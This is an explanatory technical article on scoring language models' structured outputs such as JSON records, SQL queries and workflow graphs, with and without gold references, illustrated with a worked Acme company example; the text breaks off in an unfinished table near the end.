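# Scoring generated structured outputs with and without gold references

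## What a score can compare a structured output with

A structured output is model output that must follow a formal organisation, so that a program can read it without guessing. A firm may have a language model read its invoices and fill in the fields of an accounts database, and often nobody looks at the text in between. Structured output has become, in the words of *The Format Tax* (2026), "the default interface between language models and software systems". The forms vary a good deal. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), cover 18 of them. Common kinds include:

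- a JSON record, in which braces hold named fields and square brackets hold lists: `{"city": "Leeds", "staff": 120}`
- a table, here one row under the header `city,staff`: `Leeds,120`
- a database query in the language SQL: `SELECT city FROM offices WHERE staff > 100;`
- a workflow graph, with steps as nodes and the order of work as edges: `{"nodes": ["read_mail", "summarise"], "edges": [["read_mail", "summarise"]]}`
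- diagram code, which a program turns into a drawing: `Customer->>Shop: place order`

That last line is in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, and draws an arrow from a customer to a shop. *MermaidSeqBench* (2025) tests models on diagrams like this.

Often the person who wants the output also supplies a schema, a formal description of the required form. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business documents, uses JSON Schema, the usual standard. Its schemas give each field a name, a type (text, number and so on) and a sentence describing what belongs in it. Fields may sit inside other fields or repeat in a list. If the document doesn't contain the information for a field, the output must give that field as null, which means "no value" in JSON.

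### One sentence, one gold record, three candidates

A small case shows most of what can go right or wrong. The source text is: "Acme Ltd, founded in 2009, employs 120 people in Leeds and 45 in York." The instruction asks for JSON with three fields: `name`, `founded` (an integer) and `offices` (a list, each entry with a city and a staff number). That makes six values: the name, the year, two cities and two staff numbers. Suppose somebody has written out the right answer in advance:

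```json
{"name": "Acme Ltd", "founded": 2009,
 "offices": [{"city": "Leeds", "staff": 120},
             {"city": "York", "staff": 45}]}
```

This is the gold reference, or gold answer. Now three models return three candidates.

```json
Candidate A
{"name": "Acme Ltd", "founded": 2009,
 "offices": [{"city": "York", "staff": 45},
             {"city": "Leeds", "staff": 120}]}

Candidate B
{"name": "Acme Ltd", "founded": 2009,
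 "offices": [{"city": "Leeds", "staff": 45},
             {"city": "York", "staff": 120}]}

Candidate C
{"name": "Acme Ltd", "founded": "2009",
 "offices": [{"city": "Leeds", "staff": 120},
             {"city": "York", "staff": 45}]}
```

Candidate A lists the offices in reverse order. The instruction asked for no particular order, so A is correct even though it differs from the gold record. *Structuring the Unstructured* (Deng, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for turning text into tables, graphs and charts, points out that such outputs often have no single correct version, because rows and columns can change places and equal values can take different forms.

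Candidate B swaps the two staff numbers. Every field is there and every type is correct, but the record is wrong about both offices.

Candidate C puts the year in quotation marks, which makes it a string (text) instead of an integer. A person reading C still learns the right year, but a program that subtracts it from another year may crash. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports that two small models made this mistake, copying prices from a receipt as `"4.98"` where the schema required the number `4.98`. C breaks the instruction, but whether it counts as wrong depends on who or what will use it.

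### The four things an evaluator may consult

*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists four ingredients of evaluation in general: the context the model worked from, the criteria, a reference answer, and the generated content. For structured outputs, it helps to separate the instruction from the source material. An evaluator can then check the output on its own or against the instruction and its schema, the source, or a gold reference. Each test record in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) has a separate source text, question, schema and gold answer.

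An evaluator who has only the output can check whether it parses, meaning whether a program can read it as JSON, SQL or whatever its intended format is. Jiang and colleagues run a parser on text formats and try to render visual ones, then give 1 for success and 0 for failure. All three Acme candidates parse, but so does an empty pair of braces.

An instruction check tests whether the output meets the requirements that the instruction adds. Its most common form is schema validity, which means that the output parses and has the fields, types and nesting that the schema requires. Candidate C fails this check and candidate B passes. The check can't show whether an output gives the right number of people working in Leeds, because the instruction doesn't mention that number.

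A source-grounded check tests whether the source text or image supports the output's content. *TabReX* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2025) breaks both the source text and the generated table into small facts of the form subject, property, value (for Acme, one is "Leeds, staff, 120"). It then matches the two sets and counts the facts that are missing, added or numerically different. This requires no gold table, but a language model has to extract the facts from the text and can get them wrong.

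A score is reference-based only if it uses a gold reference. Checks against the other three sources of evidence are reference-free. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) defines a reference as a text that one can consider correct, for instance because people wrote or validated it. Evaluators treat a gold reference as correct, but it can contain mistakes. Not all gold references are written by hand. Zhang and colleagues obtain theirs in three ways. For real documents, they accept values on which several independent systems agree, and a reviewer settles the contested ones. For long lists, they start from known records and generate the document from them. For scanned forms, a person checks every field. Gold references can also be scarce. Only 121 of the 547 SQL-writing tasks in Spider 2.0-Snow have public gold queries, according to *Pervasive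 Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026).

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, is a way of making the comparison, not a fifth thing to compare with. It can grade with or without a gold answer. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for workflow graphs, runs each generated workflow on test inputs and has a judge assess the text it produces. The judge gets the instruction, the input and the result, plus a reference answer when the right result is fixed. Its scores are therefore reference-based on those tasks and reference-free on open-ended ones.

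### Checklists as partial references

The two families overlap, most of all in checklists. In StructEval, annotators turn each requirement of the instruction into a path rule. If the instruction says that every author has a name and an affiliation, one rule is `authors[1].affiliation`, which means the second author (counting starts at zero) must have a field called `affiliation`. Nobody writes a complete gold article record, so the checklist mostly tests whether the output follows the instruction. But in one published example, the instruction only requires `keywords` to be a list of strings, while the checklist includes `keywords[2]`, a third keyword. A model that supplied two keywords would follow the instruction and still lose a point. Whoever made the checklist had a particular answer in mind and included part of it in the rules.

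For outputs that produce a picture, Jiang and colleagues also attach questions with expected answers, such as how many rows the table on a web page has. Each question-answer pair is a small piece of a gold reference. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues have annotators record in advance the input and output variables and the key nodes that a workflow must have. A workflow that lacks a key node fails. The instruction already specifies the variables, but the key nodes come from the annotators' own idea of how to solve the task.

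Rubrics, which are checklists with points for each item, often include reference answers explicitly. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), each item has a criterion, a weight and a reference taken from facts in the image. When a dataset's existing answers are poor, the rubric's makers leave them out to keep their errors from affecting the rubric. For a medical task in *ExpertLongBench* (2025), some checklist items are included only if the relevant observation appears in the human reference. The labels "reference-based" and "reference-free" are no clearer outside structured outputs. Lan and colleagues class the summary metric HighRES as reference-free, but add that it needs people to mark the important source sentences as stand-ins for a reference. Ito and colleagues describe pseudo-references, which are answers that another model writes and that are then used as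 gold references.

A partial reference can omit most of what an official evaluator checks. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, compares generated rubrics with a full list of the cells that the official evaluator inspects and their expected values. Rubrics of four to six criteria recovered only 15 to 17 percent of that list because they spot-check a few values, so a workbook could satisfy such a rubric and still have errors in most of its cells.

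*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotators, who label the test data before any model is tested, from evaluators, who judge the outputs afterwards. If an annotator only translates the instruction into a checklist rule, the rule adds no answer, because anyone with the instruction could rebuild it. If the annotator works out something the instruction leaves open, such as a value from the source or a necessary step, and records it as expected, the checklist contains some gold. As with any gold reference, the annotator may be wrong or may have overlooked another good answer.

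### Words for how well a score does

Precision is the share of output values that are right, and recall is the share of gold values that the output recovers. Missing records therefore lower recall, while invented ones lower precision. Suppose a model leaves York out of the Acme record and gets everything else right. All four values it returns are correct, so precision is 4/4 = 1, but the gold record has six values, so recall is 4/6, or about 0.67. If another model finds both offices and invents a third in Hull with ten staff, six of its eight values are right, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 1.

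F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that omitted York gets an F1 of 0.80, and the model that wrongly added Hull gets about 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by returning one safe value or by listing every city in England. These scores all require a rule for when two values match and which list entries to compare, and candidate A shows how much the scores depend on that rule.

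A score can pass a wrong output (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). Chavan found a false acceptance when a small model was given a task that required a web search and an email, and produced only the search. The output was still valid because the schema required only at least one action. Chavan's strict comparison also produced false rejections, such as marking "TechCorp Inc" wrong because the expected answer, "TechCorp Inc.", had a full stop. Ten of the apparent content errors in that study were artefacts of this sort, and thirteen were real. Singh and colleagues knowingly accept the same risk. Their main score gives a model no credit for answering "United States" as a film director's nationality if the gold answer is "American".

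Researchers often compare rankings to find out whether a score agrees with people. Anvekar and colleagues had people rank twelve altered versions of each table by how faithful they were to the original, then checked how closely various automatic scores reproduced that order. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's version counts the pairs of outputs that the two rankings order alike, subtracts the pairs they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. With three outputs and the last two swapped, that gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's version uses how many places each output has moved, and gives 0.5 for the same swap. A high rank correlation means that a score sorts outputs much as people do, but it does not show where to set the threshold between pass and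 fail.

### Difficult form and difficult content

A task can be hard in its structure or its content, and a single label such as "hard" doesn't distinguish the two. Structural difficulty is how hard the required form is to produce. Content difficulty is how hard it is to find or work out the right values, whatever the form. The Acme record is easy in both ways. If the source gave Acme's headcount as 165, with 45 in York and the rest in Leeds, the model would have to subtract to get the Leeds figure. This would make the content harder but leave the JSON unchanged. If the source listed 300 offices, each value would be as easy to read as before, but the structure would be harder because the model would have to keep a long list in order.

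Deng and colleagues grade datasets on the reasoning they require and the complexity of their structure. Copying stated facts is easy, working out what "it" refers to is harder, and reconstructing a timeline from scattered events is harder still. For structure, a table with merged cells or several layers of headers ranks above a plain grid. The two grades can differ widely. LiveSum, a dataset of sports texts, has their highest grade for reasoning and their lowest for structure, while DescToTTo, which covers open-domain tables, has the opposite.

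Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, divides structural difficulty into the number of fields, the depth of nesting and the length of lists. Sports results nested six levels deep came out valid 90 percent of the time, because their structure repeats. Research papers, nested five levels deep, came out valid only 39 percent of the time, because some contained more than a hundred citations. Depth is therefore a poor measure of structural difficulty. Singh and colleagues call a schema hard if it has three or more levels or contains a list of objects, and by that rule even the two-office Acme record is hard.

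Difficulty matters to scoring because different checks detect different errors. An instruction check can detect a broken list of 300 offices without any information about Acme, but it can't detect a subtraction error. An evaluator therefore has to decide when a gold reference is needed, when checks against the instruction suffice, and how to combine the two as the form, the content or both get harder.

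## How outputs are compared with a gold structure

The strictest comparison requires the output and the gold reference to be the same text, character for character. Candidate A in the Acme example fails only because it lists York before Leeds. Scores made for ordinary prose can be too lenient. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and Deng and colleagues find that it misses both meaning and structure. Candidate B would score well on it because B has the same words and numbers as the gold record, with only two swapped. Methods built for structured outputs first break both objects into parts, and they differ mainly in which parts they treat as equal.

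### Comparing values path by path

The simplest method flattens the JSON into a list of paths, each leading to one value. The gold Acme record has six:

```
name             = "Acme Ltd"
founded          = 2009
offices[0].city  = "Leeds"
offices[0].staff = 120
offices[1].city  = "York"
offices[1].staff = 45
```

The evaluator looks up each path from the gold structure in the output and counts the values that agree. This gives value accuracy, the share of gold values that the output reproduces exactly in the right place. The order of named fields makes no difference, but the order of list entries does, because an entry's position is part of its path.

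Comparing offices by position penalizes candidate A for listing them in a different order. Its first office is York where the gold record has Leeds, so all four office values disagree and A scores 2/6. Candidate B has both cities in the expected places but the wrong staff numbers, so it scores 4/6 and beats A, whose values are all correct. If the evaluator pairs the offices by city before comparing them, A scores 6/6 and B still scores 4/6. Candidate C, which has its year in quotation marks, scores 5/6 if the evaluator compares types and 6/6 if it converts everything to text first.

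Pairing entries by a field such as city works only if that field identifies each entry and the model has copied it correctly. A more general method scores every gold entry against every output entry and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Repeatedly taking the best remaining pair can miss that total. For example, if gold entry 1 scores 0.9 and 0.8 against output entries 1 and 2, and gold entry 2 scores 0.8 and 0.1, taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing totals 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the highest total without trying every pairing.

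*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) applies this idea at every level of a JSON record. The software scores two offices by comparing their fields, uses those scores to pair the offices, and then uses the result to score the whole record. For a list, it divides the total similarity of the pairs by the number of matched, missing and extra entries. Schema annotations set each field's weight and whether it is compared exactly, by similarity of spelling or, for numbers, by 1/(1 + difference).

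Comparing level by level changes how much an error lowers the score. If a model omits York, a flat count gives 4/6, or 0.67. With equal weights, Drchal's method gives 1 for the name, 1 for the year and 0.5 for the list of offices, which averages to 0.83. Even a list of 300 offices would count no more than the company's name, unless the designer gave the list a higher weight.

The schema can also declare how order matters in each list. Offices can be listed in any order, the steps of a plan must be in sequence, and in a pair such as start year and end year, each position has its own meaning. Drchal notes that competing tools don't offer this choice. For example, one of the two benchmarks named ExtractBench uses a language model to pair list entries.

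Path matching also penalizes extra nesting. If a model puts the whole Acme record inside an extra field, `{"company": {...}}`, every path changes and value accuracy falls to 0/6, although all six values and the relations between them are right.

### Counting edits between trees

Tree edit distance (TED) treats each structure as a tree and counts the fewest node insertions, deletions and renamings that turn one into the other. An extra layer of nesting adds little to the distance, because inserting a node above existing ones counts as one edit, however many nodes lie below it. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) uses TED to measure nesting errors, such as an address attached to the whole record when it belongs to one user, and scores the content separately after flattening the structure.

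Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STARFLOW*, use the distance to test models that turn sketches of workflows into JSON. With F as the generated workflow, Fr as the reference and |F| as the number of nodes in F, their similarity is:

similarity = 1 − TED(F, Fr) / (|F| + |Fr|)

Here is a small case with five nodes on each side:

```
Gold                        Output
workflow                    workflow
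├─ on: email_received       ├─ on: email_received
├─ look_up_customer         ├─ find_customer
└─ if: urgent               ├─ if: urgent
   └─ notify_manager        └─ notify_manager
```

Renaming `find_customer` takes one edit. Moving `notify_manager` back under the condition takes two, a deletion and an insertion. The distance is 3 and the similarity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The rename may be harmless, but the misplaced step now notifies the manager about every email.

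The formula gives two workflows of the same shape a score of at least 0.5, even if they have no label in common, because workflows with n nodes each need at most n renames and 1 − n/2n = 0.5. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes for testing code generation, divides by the size of the larger tree instead, which would give 0 to the pair with no common labels and 0.4 to the example above. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula. Bechard and colleagues also weight changes to actions more heavily than changes to their inputs, so their published figures don't follow the simple count used here.

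Another of their measures, component match, ignores the tree and divides the number of components that both workflows contain by the number that appear in either. GPT-4o scored 0.79 on tree similarity but only 0.32 on component match, while a much smaller model trained on this kind of workflow scored 0.96 and 0.93. Bechard and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had not learned the platform's names. A model that writes `create_user` where the platform has `create_a_user` gets no credit for that component. The platform can't run a component it doesn't have, so this strictness is appropriate even though it looks harsh to a human reader.

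Other comparison methods accept synonyms. In *STED and Consistency Scoring*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present Semantic Tree Edit Distance (STED), which compares names and text values by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words so that similar meanings get similar numbers. STED first turns a name like `userName` into "user name", and it compares numeric values exactly. It pairs the children of each node with the Hungarian algorithm, so their order doesn't affect the score. They built STED to test whether a model gives consistent answers to the same prompt, but one of the two trees it compares can also be a gold reference.

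Wang and colleagues replaced every field name in 75 JSON records with an equivalent one, which lowered ordinary tree similarity to 0.76 and STED to 0.86. But when they changed the meaning of the values, STED still averaged 0.95, compared with 0.98 for rewording that kept the meaning. A threshold low enough to accept the records with renamed fields would also accept most of the records with wrong content.

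STED is much stricter about nesting. Grouping a street and a city under a new `address` field reduced the score to 0. Wang and colleagues defend this by pointing out that regrouping breaks the programs that read the output, but renaming a field breaks them too.

### Matching the steps of a workflow graph

A tree can't represent a workflow step that has to wait for several others, because each node in a tree has only one parent. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares graphs. Its benchmark, WorFBench, describes each step in plain words and uses edges to show which steps must come before others.

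The evaluator first matches steps in the output to steps in the gold structure. It compares their descriptions by embedding, discards every pair below a similarity threshold, and picks the best one-to-one pairing from the rest. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.8 in *WORKFLOWPERTURB* and found that rewording a step without changing its meaning could push its similarity below the threshold.

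Two scores then use the same pairs. Chain F1 looks for the longest sequence of matched steps that come in the same order in both workflows, with gaps allowed. Since a graph with parallel steps permits several valid orders, the evaluator tries up to 20 of them and keeps the best result. Graph F1 looks for the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same edges among themselves in both graphs. If that set has k steps, then:

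precision = k / |Vpred|  
recall = k / |Vgold|

Here |Vpred| and |Vgold| are the numbers of steps in the output and in the gold workflow. If a model drops three of ten steps and leaves the other seven and their edges intact, precision is 7/7, recall is 7/10, and F1 is 0.82.

The condition about edges is strict enough to penalize a sensible connection between steps. Suppose the gold workflow is a single line of ten steps, and the model leaves out steps 5 to 7 but sensibly connects step 4 to step 8. The gold graph has no such edge, so steps 4 and 8 can't both belong to the shared set. This leaves k = 6 and lowers Graph F1 to 0.71, while Chain F1 stays at 0.82. Graph F1 would have been higher if the model had omitted that edge and left the workflow in two pieces.

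Parallel steps widen the gap between the two scores further. Suppose the gold workflow runs A, then B and C in parallel, then D, and the model runs A, B, C and D in sequence. The model's order is valid, so Chain F1 is 1. But the largest set of steps with the same edges in both graphs contains only two of the four steps, so Graph F1 is 0.5, even though the model's plan would do the same work, only more slowly. Qiao and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored around 15 points lower on graphs than on chains. They read the gap as a weakness in planning, but some of it may come from the strictness of Graph F1.

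For workflows made of tool calls, an evaluator can avoid the problem of wording. *FlowScout* (2026) finds the longest common sequence of calls and counts two calls as the same only if the tool and all its arguments are identical.

Arbitrary identifiers cause a different problem. One correct output may number its people 1 to 6 and another 91 to 96, and a value-by-value comparison would mark every reference to a person as wrong. Drchal hides the identifiers, pairs the records by their other fields, and then checks whether each reference points to the matching record. If two people share a name and a role, their links to others can tell them apart. For instance, Alice may mentor one Dave and Carol the other. Finding the best match in every possible graph would be very slow, so the software uses a quick approximation.

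### Running both queries

Many different SQL queries can answer the same question. For example, a query can find the latest date in a table by sorting the dates in descending order and taking the first, or by selecting the maximum. Execution accuracy therefore ignores the form of the query and checks whether the model's query and the gold query return the same result on the same database. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) relies on this yes-or-no measure because comparing the text of queries would reject correct alternatives.

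A wrong query can return the same result as the gold query by accident. Suppose the question is which offices have more than 100 staff. The gold query has the condition `staff > 100`, and the model writes `staff > 50`. Both queries return the same offices if no office in the database has between 51 and 100 staff.

| Database | Offices and staff | Gold query returns | Model's query returns |
|---|---|---|---|
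| 1 | Leeds 120, York 45 | Leeds | Leeds |
| 2 | Leeds 120, York 45, Hull 80 | Leeds | Leeds, Hull |

The two queries return the same result on the first database because it has no office with 51 to 100 people. The second database does have such an office, so the results differ. If the model had written `staff >= 100`, neither database would have exposed the error, because neither has an office with exactly 100 people.

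Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, show how to choose such databases automatically. They make about 94 near misses for each gold query through small changes, such as a different number, comparison sign or column, or a missing clause. Then they generate random databases, mixing in the constants from the gold query and values close to them, and keep a database if it exposes a near miss that the earlier ones didn't. From 1,000 random databases for each database layout, they kept an average of 42 per query. The full 1,000 exposed more than 99 percent of the near misses, and most of the rest meant the same as the gold query.

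Checking a generated SQL query only on the original database can accept a wrong query whose result matches the gold result by accident. Across 21 systems submitted to Spider, a benchmark of questions to turn into SQL, this happened for 6.5 percent of queries on average, and for 11.0 percent of those in the hardest group. Checking on many databases is fast enough for a benchmark. Running the gold queries on all the databases took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with about one minute on the originals.

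Testing on more databases can't remove every error. A query that differs from the gold one only in a very rare case may still pass, and the gold query, which the method assumes is right, is sometimes wrong. The method can also reject correct queries. In a database of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more" should select the same games, but a random database may contain a game that A won with fewer points. Zhong, Yu and Klein suggest that dataset makers define which databases are possible.

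The same approach works for other outputs that a program can run. *FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 141 workflow tasks with 694 test cases and compares only the final outputs with gold answers. Two workflows therefore count as equal if they give the same answers on the tests, even if they have no steps in common. Someone still has to supply the correct answers, but doesn't have to choose a single correct workflow.

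### The scheme behind the formulas

Many of these methods are closer to each other than their names suggest. Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, describe them in three moves: define how similar two parts are, on a scale from 0 to 1; find the allowed pairing of parts with the highest total similarity; and divide by the size of the output, the reference or both. If P is the output, R is the reference and S(P, R) is the highest total, then:

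precision = S(P, R) / S(P, P)  
recall = S(P, R) / S(R, R)

Comparing an object with itself gives full marks for every part, so S(P, P) is simply the number of parts in the output. The similarity of two parts can itself come from a matching of smaller parts, as with the offices and their fields. The methods above then differ in only a few settings:

| Method | When two parts match | Which pairings it allows | What it divides by |
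|---|---|---|---|
| Value accuracy | Identical values | Same path only | Gold values |
| Component match | Identical names | Any order | Components in either workflow |
| Chain F1 | Similar descriptions | Same order | Both sizes, through F1 |
| Graph F1 | Similar descriptions | Same edges | Both sizes, through F1 |

Chen and colleagues say that edit distances don't fit naturally into their framework, since these count changes and not matches. For the workflow formula, though, a little algebra closes the gap. Pair up the nodes that the edits leave in place or only rename. Every unpaired node costs one edit and every rename costs one, so

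1 − TED / (|F| + |Fr|) = 2 × (unchanged nodes + ½ × renamed nodes) / (|F| + |Fr|)

The right-hand side is an F1 score in which a renamed node earns half a point. In the urgent email example, three nodes are unchanged and one is renamed, which gives 2 × 3.5/10 = 0.7, as before. A workflow with the right shape but all the wrong labels scores 0.5 because every node earns half a point.

Execution accuracy sits further away. It compares the results of the queries instead of their parts, and gives only 1 or 0.

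### What the designer has to decide

No formula can determine which differences should count. For example, whether order matters depends on the instruction. Candidate A is correct for the instruction given, but it would be wrong if the user had asked for the largest office first. The same evaluator may therefore need to ignore order in one list and enforce it in another.

Tolerance for paraphrase also varies by field. A product code must be exact because a program will look it up, but two descriptions of the same fault can use different words. A single similarity threshold for all fields will be too loose for product codes or too strict for fault descriptions. Chen and colleagues observe that exact matching remains surprisingly common even for phrases copied from a text, although human annotators often disagree about where such phrases begin and end.

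None of these methods automatically treats 4.5 million and 4,500 thousand as the same amount. The designer can fix the unit in the schema, ask for it in a separate field, or write a comparison that converts it. Units can also distort partial credit. Under the rule 1/(1 + difference), an answer of 121 staff where the gold value is 120 scores 0.5, but the same figures in thousands, 0.121 and 0.120, score 0.999. A relative error, such as the difference divided by the gold value, would avoid this.

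How much credit a partly right answer deserves depends on how it will be used. A payment with the right name and the wrong account number is useless, but a list with 290 of 300 offices may save someone a day's work. Some scoring rules give odd results for partly right answers. Chen and colleagues describe a metric for groups of phrases that refer to the same thing. It gives no credit if one phrase is wrong, but full credit if the model finds a single correct phrase and misses all the others. One-to-one pairing has a similar effect on workflows. If a model merges two gold steps into one, the merged step can match only one of them, even if it does the work of both.

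Finally, there may be more than one right answer. A model asked for the oldest person might return a name, or a name with an age. Zhong, Yu and Klein suggest collecting several gold queries in such cases. The evaluator can score the output against each and keep the best result, much as Chain F1 does with the valid orders of a graph. It should choose one reference for the whole output rather than a different one for each field. Otherwise, if one gold record gives a price in pounds and another gives it in dollars, an output that pairs the dollar amount with the pound sign would get full marks.

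## How outputs are checked without a gold structure

Every comparison so far requires a correct answer. A firm that receives a thousand new invoices a day doesn't have one for each, which is why it needs the model. It can still use reference-free checks. Checks that use information beyond the output itself usually find more errors, but they require more resources and can introduce mistakes.

### Parsing and schema validation

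A parser reads the output as JSON or reports the place where it had to give up. A validator then compares the parsed record with the schema. Here is a schema for the Acme record:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "required": ["name", "founded", "offices"],
 "properties": {
   "name": {"type": "string"},
   "founded": {"type": "integer"},
   "offices": {"type": "array", "items": {
     "type": "object",
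     "required": ["city", "staff"],
     "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"},
                    "staff": {"type": "integer"}}}}}}
```

The validator first checks that the top-level object has the three required fields and that they have the right types, then does the same for every entry in the list of offices. Candidate A passes because the schema doesn't fix the order of the offices. Candidate B passes too, because 45 and 120 are both integers and the schema doesn't link either number to Leeds. Candidate C fails because its `founded` value is a string.

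*Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every field is optional unless the schema lists it under `required`, and that the validator ignores fields the schema doesn't mention. It gives the example of a schema for trees with the fields `data` and `children`, which accepts a record with the misspelled fields `daat` and `hcilreden`. Without its two `required` lines, the Acme schema would likewise accept `{"nmae": "Acme Ltd"}`. Even with them, it accepts an empty list of offices or an invented `ceo` field. An extra keyword can forbid unlisted fields, but checking the number of offices requires the source text.

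*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example of correctly formatted output with wrong values. An invoice dated February 12, 2024 is for $1,530.00, but the model returns the date `2024-02-31` and the amount `1530.50`. A schema that requires real calendar dates would reject February 31, but a general invoice schema cannot reject the extra 50 cents.

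Outputs that fit their schemas can still contain many wrong values. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) is a dataset of records that a model extracted from web pages, and the records fit their schemas by construction. Three of the paper's authors checked 100 records against the pages and changed 272 of the 858 values, or 31.7 percent. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), automatic scoring also flagged many schema-valid outputs, and the paper recommends that teams report validity and correctness as separate numbers.

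Validation needs no model calls and normally takes a fraction of a second. Attouche and colleagues found that it can be much slower in theory, because a recent version of JSON Schema allows a reference to change its meaning depending on the schema that leads to it. This makes validation PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known. But if the schema stays the same, as when an evaluator checks thousands of outputs against it, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the records.

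### Rules and questions from the instruction

Many instructions describe the required structure in plain words, without a schema. For these, Jiang and colleagues have a language model draft path rules such as `authors[1].affiliation`, which human reviewers then correct. The evaluator checks whether each path exists in the output, and the score is the share that do.

Rules for the Acme record might be `name`, `founded`, `offices[0].city` and `offices[1].staff`. All three candidates get full marks, even C, because the rules don't test types. StructEval's own example has the same gap. The instruction requires an integer publication year, but the rule `publication.year` only tests whether the field exists. The instruction also requires exactly two authors, but the rule about the second author would not detect a third. Path rules are therefore weaker than a well-written schema, but they also work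 on formats such as CSV and XML.

For web pages, diagrams and other visual outputs, the evaluator searches the code for expected words and then renders it. GPT-4.1-mini, a model that can read images, receives the picture with a list of questions and expected answers, and marks every pair as true or false in a single call. This check can detect errors that a parser would accept, such as a missing table row or a wrong button label.

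The questions can also be faulty. Human experts judged 88.9 percent of 397 question-answer pairs fair, meaning a model could reasonably answer them from the picture alone. Unfair questions are typically about precise numbers or interactive parts of a page. One published example asks for the class of a table's second row, but the expected answer, `highlight`, is a name in the page's code and doesn't appear in the picture. The judge was right on 98.3 percent of the fair pairs but on only about 14 percent of the unfair ones. A correct page may therefore lose a point on roughly one question in nine.

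### Running the workflow

A workflow can look right and still fail, so Zhong and colleagues test workflows in two stages. A workflow passes the first stage if:

1. the response has the required parts and its JSON parses
2. the JSON converts to the workflow platform's own format and the platform can import it
3. its input and output variables match those recorded in advance
4. an LLM judge finds that it agrees with the model's own plan and contains the key nodes.

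The second stage consists of runs on three test inputs for each instruction. A run fails if it stops with an error, returns nothing or produces a file of the wrong type, or if the judge finds that its text doesn't meet all the requirements.

All 15 tested models did worse in the second stage than in the first. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed the first stage on 80.2 percent of instructions and resolved 60.2 percent of test cases in the second. GLM-4.6 passed on 62.5 percent of instructions and resolved 35.0 percent of test cases. On education tasks, GLM-4.6's workflows passed the first stage 72.7 percent of the time but resolved 25.3 percent of test cases.

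In the published procedure, the second stage counts a run that returns only a file as resolved if the file has the right type, so a workflow that should draw a cat but draws a car would pass. The judge can also be wrong, although in a sample of its verdicts, three reviewers all agreed that it had followed its instructions in 97.2 percent of first-stage cases and 93.1 percent of second-stage cases.

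Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI*, show how much an evaluator can miss by not running the workflow. ComfyUI is a program in which users build image-processing workflows by connecting nodes. One of their checks tests whether every input of a node refers to an output that exists, and 98.3 percent of the nodes in their system's workflows passed it. An LLM judge that rated how well the workflows fitted their tasks gave them 86.9 percent. But when people ran the workflows and looked at the results, only 61.1 percent did what the instructions asked. On a second set of 30 tasks, the three figures were 98.0, 93.4 and 36.7 percent. The test sets are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

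Running workflows takes money and effort. Zhong and colleagues need a working copy of the platform with all its extensions, and they pay for the judge and every model a workflow calls. Li and colleagues ran each workflow by hand.

### Comparing a table with its source text

None of the checks so far catches candidate B's error, because finding it requires reading the sentence about Acme. TabReX, the metric by Anvekar and colleagues, compares a table with its source text in three steps.

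The method first turns the table and the text into triples of subject, property and value. Fixed rules are enough for the table, since each row gives a subject, each column header a property and each filled cell a value. A language model extracts the facts from the text, following a detailed prompt about how to name subjects and properties.

Next, it aligns the two sets of triples. It automatically matches triples that have the same subject and property, and a language model looks for matches among the rest, such as "GDP growth (YoY)" and "growth_rate_2021". The model also converts units and records the difference between paired numbers. Unmatched triples count as missing if they appear only in the text, and as extra if they appear only in the table.

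Finally, two formulas turn the result into penalties:

table penalty = β_missing × (α_row × M_row/N_row + α_col × M_col/N_col) + β_extra × (α_row × E_row/N_row + α_col × E_col/N_col)

cell penalty = α_cell × (β_missing × M_cell + β_extra × E_cell + β_partial × Γ) / N_cell

M and E are the numbers of missing and extra rows, columns or cells, and N is the corresponding total in the source. Γ is the sum of the deviations between paired numbers, each scaled to the size of the numbers and multiplied by 0.9. The score is the sum of the two penalties, so a perfect score is 0.

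Users can set the weights according to which errors matter most to them. By default, β is 1.0 for missing information, 0.9 for extra information and 0.8 for partly correct values, while α is 0.9 for rows, 1.0 for columns and 0.8 for cells. A hospital that must not lose a diagnosis could raise β_missing, and a bank worried about invented payments could raise β_extra.

To apply this to candidate B, put its two offices in a table and compare them with the part of the sentence about offices:

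| Fact | Source text | Candidate B | Difference |
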